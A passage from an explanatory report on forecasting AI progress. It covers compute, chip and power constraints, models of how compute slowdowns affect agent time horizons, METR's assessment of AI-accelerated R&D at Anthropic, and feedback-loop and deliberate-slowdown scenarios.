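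Electricity is harder to assess because a training run can use several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet has tripled each year. A company that started with one gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes, would need 81 gigawatts after four years of tripling.

The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and uses close to a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest data center would then be doubling about every 11 months, half the pace of training compute. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so a shortage in 2028 would be hard to fix with money spent that year. Forecasters also get some warning, because they can count the sites under construction.

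Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the main trends could continue through 2030. Training compute could stay on trend if the largest runs still use only a small share of available chips. Chip supply is the input most likely to slow the trends first, since it is already growing too slowly to support fivefold growth indefinitely.

### What a compute slowdown would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay progress in AI agents. They start by assuming that the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms:

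horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the compute, A doubles. F is the function that turns this effective compute into a time horizon.

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. The model assumes that this experimental compute is the only limit on how fast algorithms improve. It also allows for ideas getting harder to find, as they did in chip research. After a period of adjustment, this gives

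growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A compute slowdown therefore affects the horizon in two ways: training runs grow more slowly, and so does the quality of the algorithms.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, in their model, this makes the two growth rates proportional:

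future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

The formula gives later dates than the simple trend when applied to OpenAI's past spending and the company's own spending projection up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The horizon at 50% success reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is further behind, so more of its growth is still to come when compute growth slows.

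To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. But the researchers don't consider the result decisive. They inferred many of the horizons from other tests, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models.

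Recent progress fits the model less well. Growth in training compute has not sped up since 2020, but the time horizon now doubles in less than four months instead of seven, so some other input must have grown faster or become more effective. The forecast dates are also too late if the latest measurements are right. The best agents already have a 50% horizon of about a working week, which is two doublings short of a month, so a slowdown in 2028 would probably come too late to delay a one-month horizon. It could still delay when agents can complete longer tasks or work more reliably.

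### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning could explain the faster progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

The gain may be temporary because companies started out spending so little on reinforcement learning. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, increasing that amount a hundredfold only doubles its total compute, but another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

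Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget. Progress should then slow toward the earlier pace unless researchers find another method with as much room to grow. METR's November 2026 results show no such slowdown yet.

### AI as a research input

Companies now also use AI to develop AI. This could offset slower growth in compute by helping researchers find better algorithms, write code faster and choose better experiments. The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

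METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Mowshowitz, they received test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithms, staffing figures and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

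METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This is in line with the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index. Estimates of the speed-up depend on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analyzing the tests, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

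Even so, most forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a large one.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80% share means AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would still be about 1.2 times as fast.

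In informal polls, employees estimated a much larger effect on their own work, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Infobae reports that AI mostly assists human researchers for now, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

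Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but acknowledged that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. Even seeing the redacted evidence would not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

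### Is it AI, or more computing power?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test those ideas. The calculation uses a model in which

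software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work by people and AI. If the company doubles both labor and research compute, progress is twice as fast. If it doubles labor alone, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed of progress with labor alone, it would need 3.5 times as much. By the same formula, a workforce that was really 12 times as productive would have made progress almost four times as fast, even without more compute. This suggests that the employees overestimated their gains.

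The argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute. A company with a reason to buy more chips may not be able to get them, especially in a shortage. But AI labor also needs compute, and its use is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month. At that rate, a researcher who spent $100 this month would spend about $400,000 in the same month next year. This growth can't last long, so the chip supply that limits training may soon limit the number of AI workers too.

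A different explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up came from reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time gain a year later.

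This account fits the industry-wide data well. Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, with no sign that the best models sped up a second time. The account is also partly compatible with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. If Anthropic's speed-up came from reinforcement learning, its faster pace should level off and may later decline, but if it came from AI research assistants, the pace should increase further as those assistants improve.

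### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI, but this doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After METR's report, he considered the first step much stronger than he had thought, the second stronger, and the third a little stronger.

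Compute matters most in the second step. Some economists argue that extra labor achieves little unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest form of this view, because labor doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in compute. Tadepalli's argument weakens that inference, because the experiments may also have had more compute. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later, and concludes that it "could go either way".

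METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a common mathematical version of the feedback. It resembles the model of Whitfill and colleagues, but the research input is now AI labor, which itself grows as algorithms improve. If the amount of compute stays fixed, then

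growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

A again measures algorithms, λ measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A comes sooner than the last, even without more chips. For example, each doubling makes growth 15% faster if λ − β is 0.2. If it is −0.2, each doubling makes growth 13% slower, and maintaining the pace requires more compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule out acceleration without more chips by assuming that only compute limits research.

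Ord adds that each pass through the loop takes time, because a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. If this takes at least a month, there can be no more than 12 generations a year, however capable the models are. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while, but it can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time per generation also falls toward zero. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Generations may therefore already be short, although companies can develop several models at once.

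### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to slow an input's growth before the input reaches a limit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it. In an assessment that covered the following weeks, METR estimated that in October Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

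Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

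A temporary pause would affect the trend much less than a lasting limit. If every leading developer stopped for three months and then resumed at the old pace, the time horizon would be three months behind the 3.6-month doubling trend, or 0.8 doublings below it. It might catch up, because chipmakers would keep delivering chips during the pause and the next training runs could be larger. If only one company paused, other developers could keep raising the record, since METR's chart follows the best models from any developer.

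A limit that halved the growth rate of compute would have a larger effect. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 7.2 months, and after two years the horizon would be a tenth as long as it would have been without the limit. AI research assistants could offset some of this if they improved algorithms without needing many more experiments. If Tadepalli is right that these assistants need more research compute to be useful, a limit on compute for both experiments and training runs would be much harder to offset.
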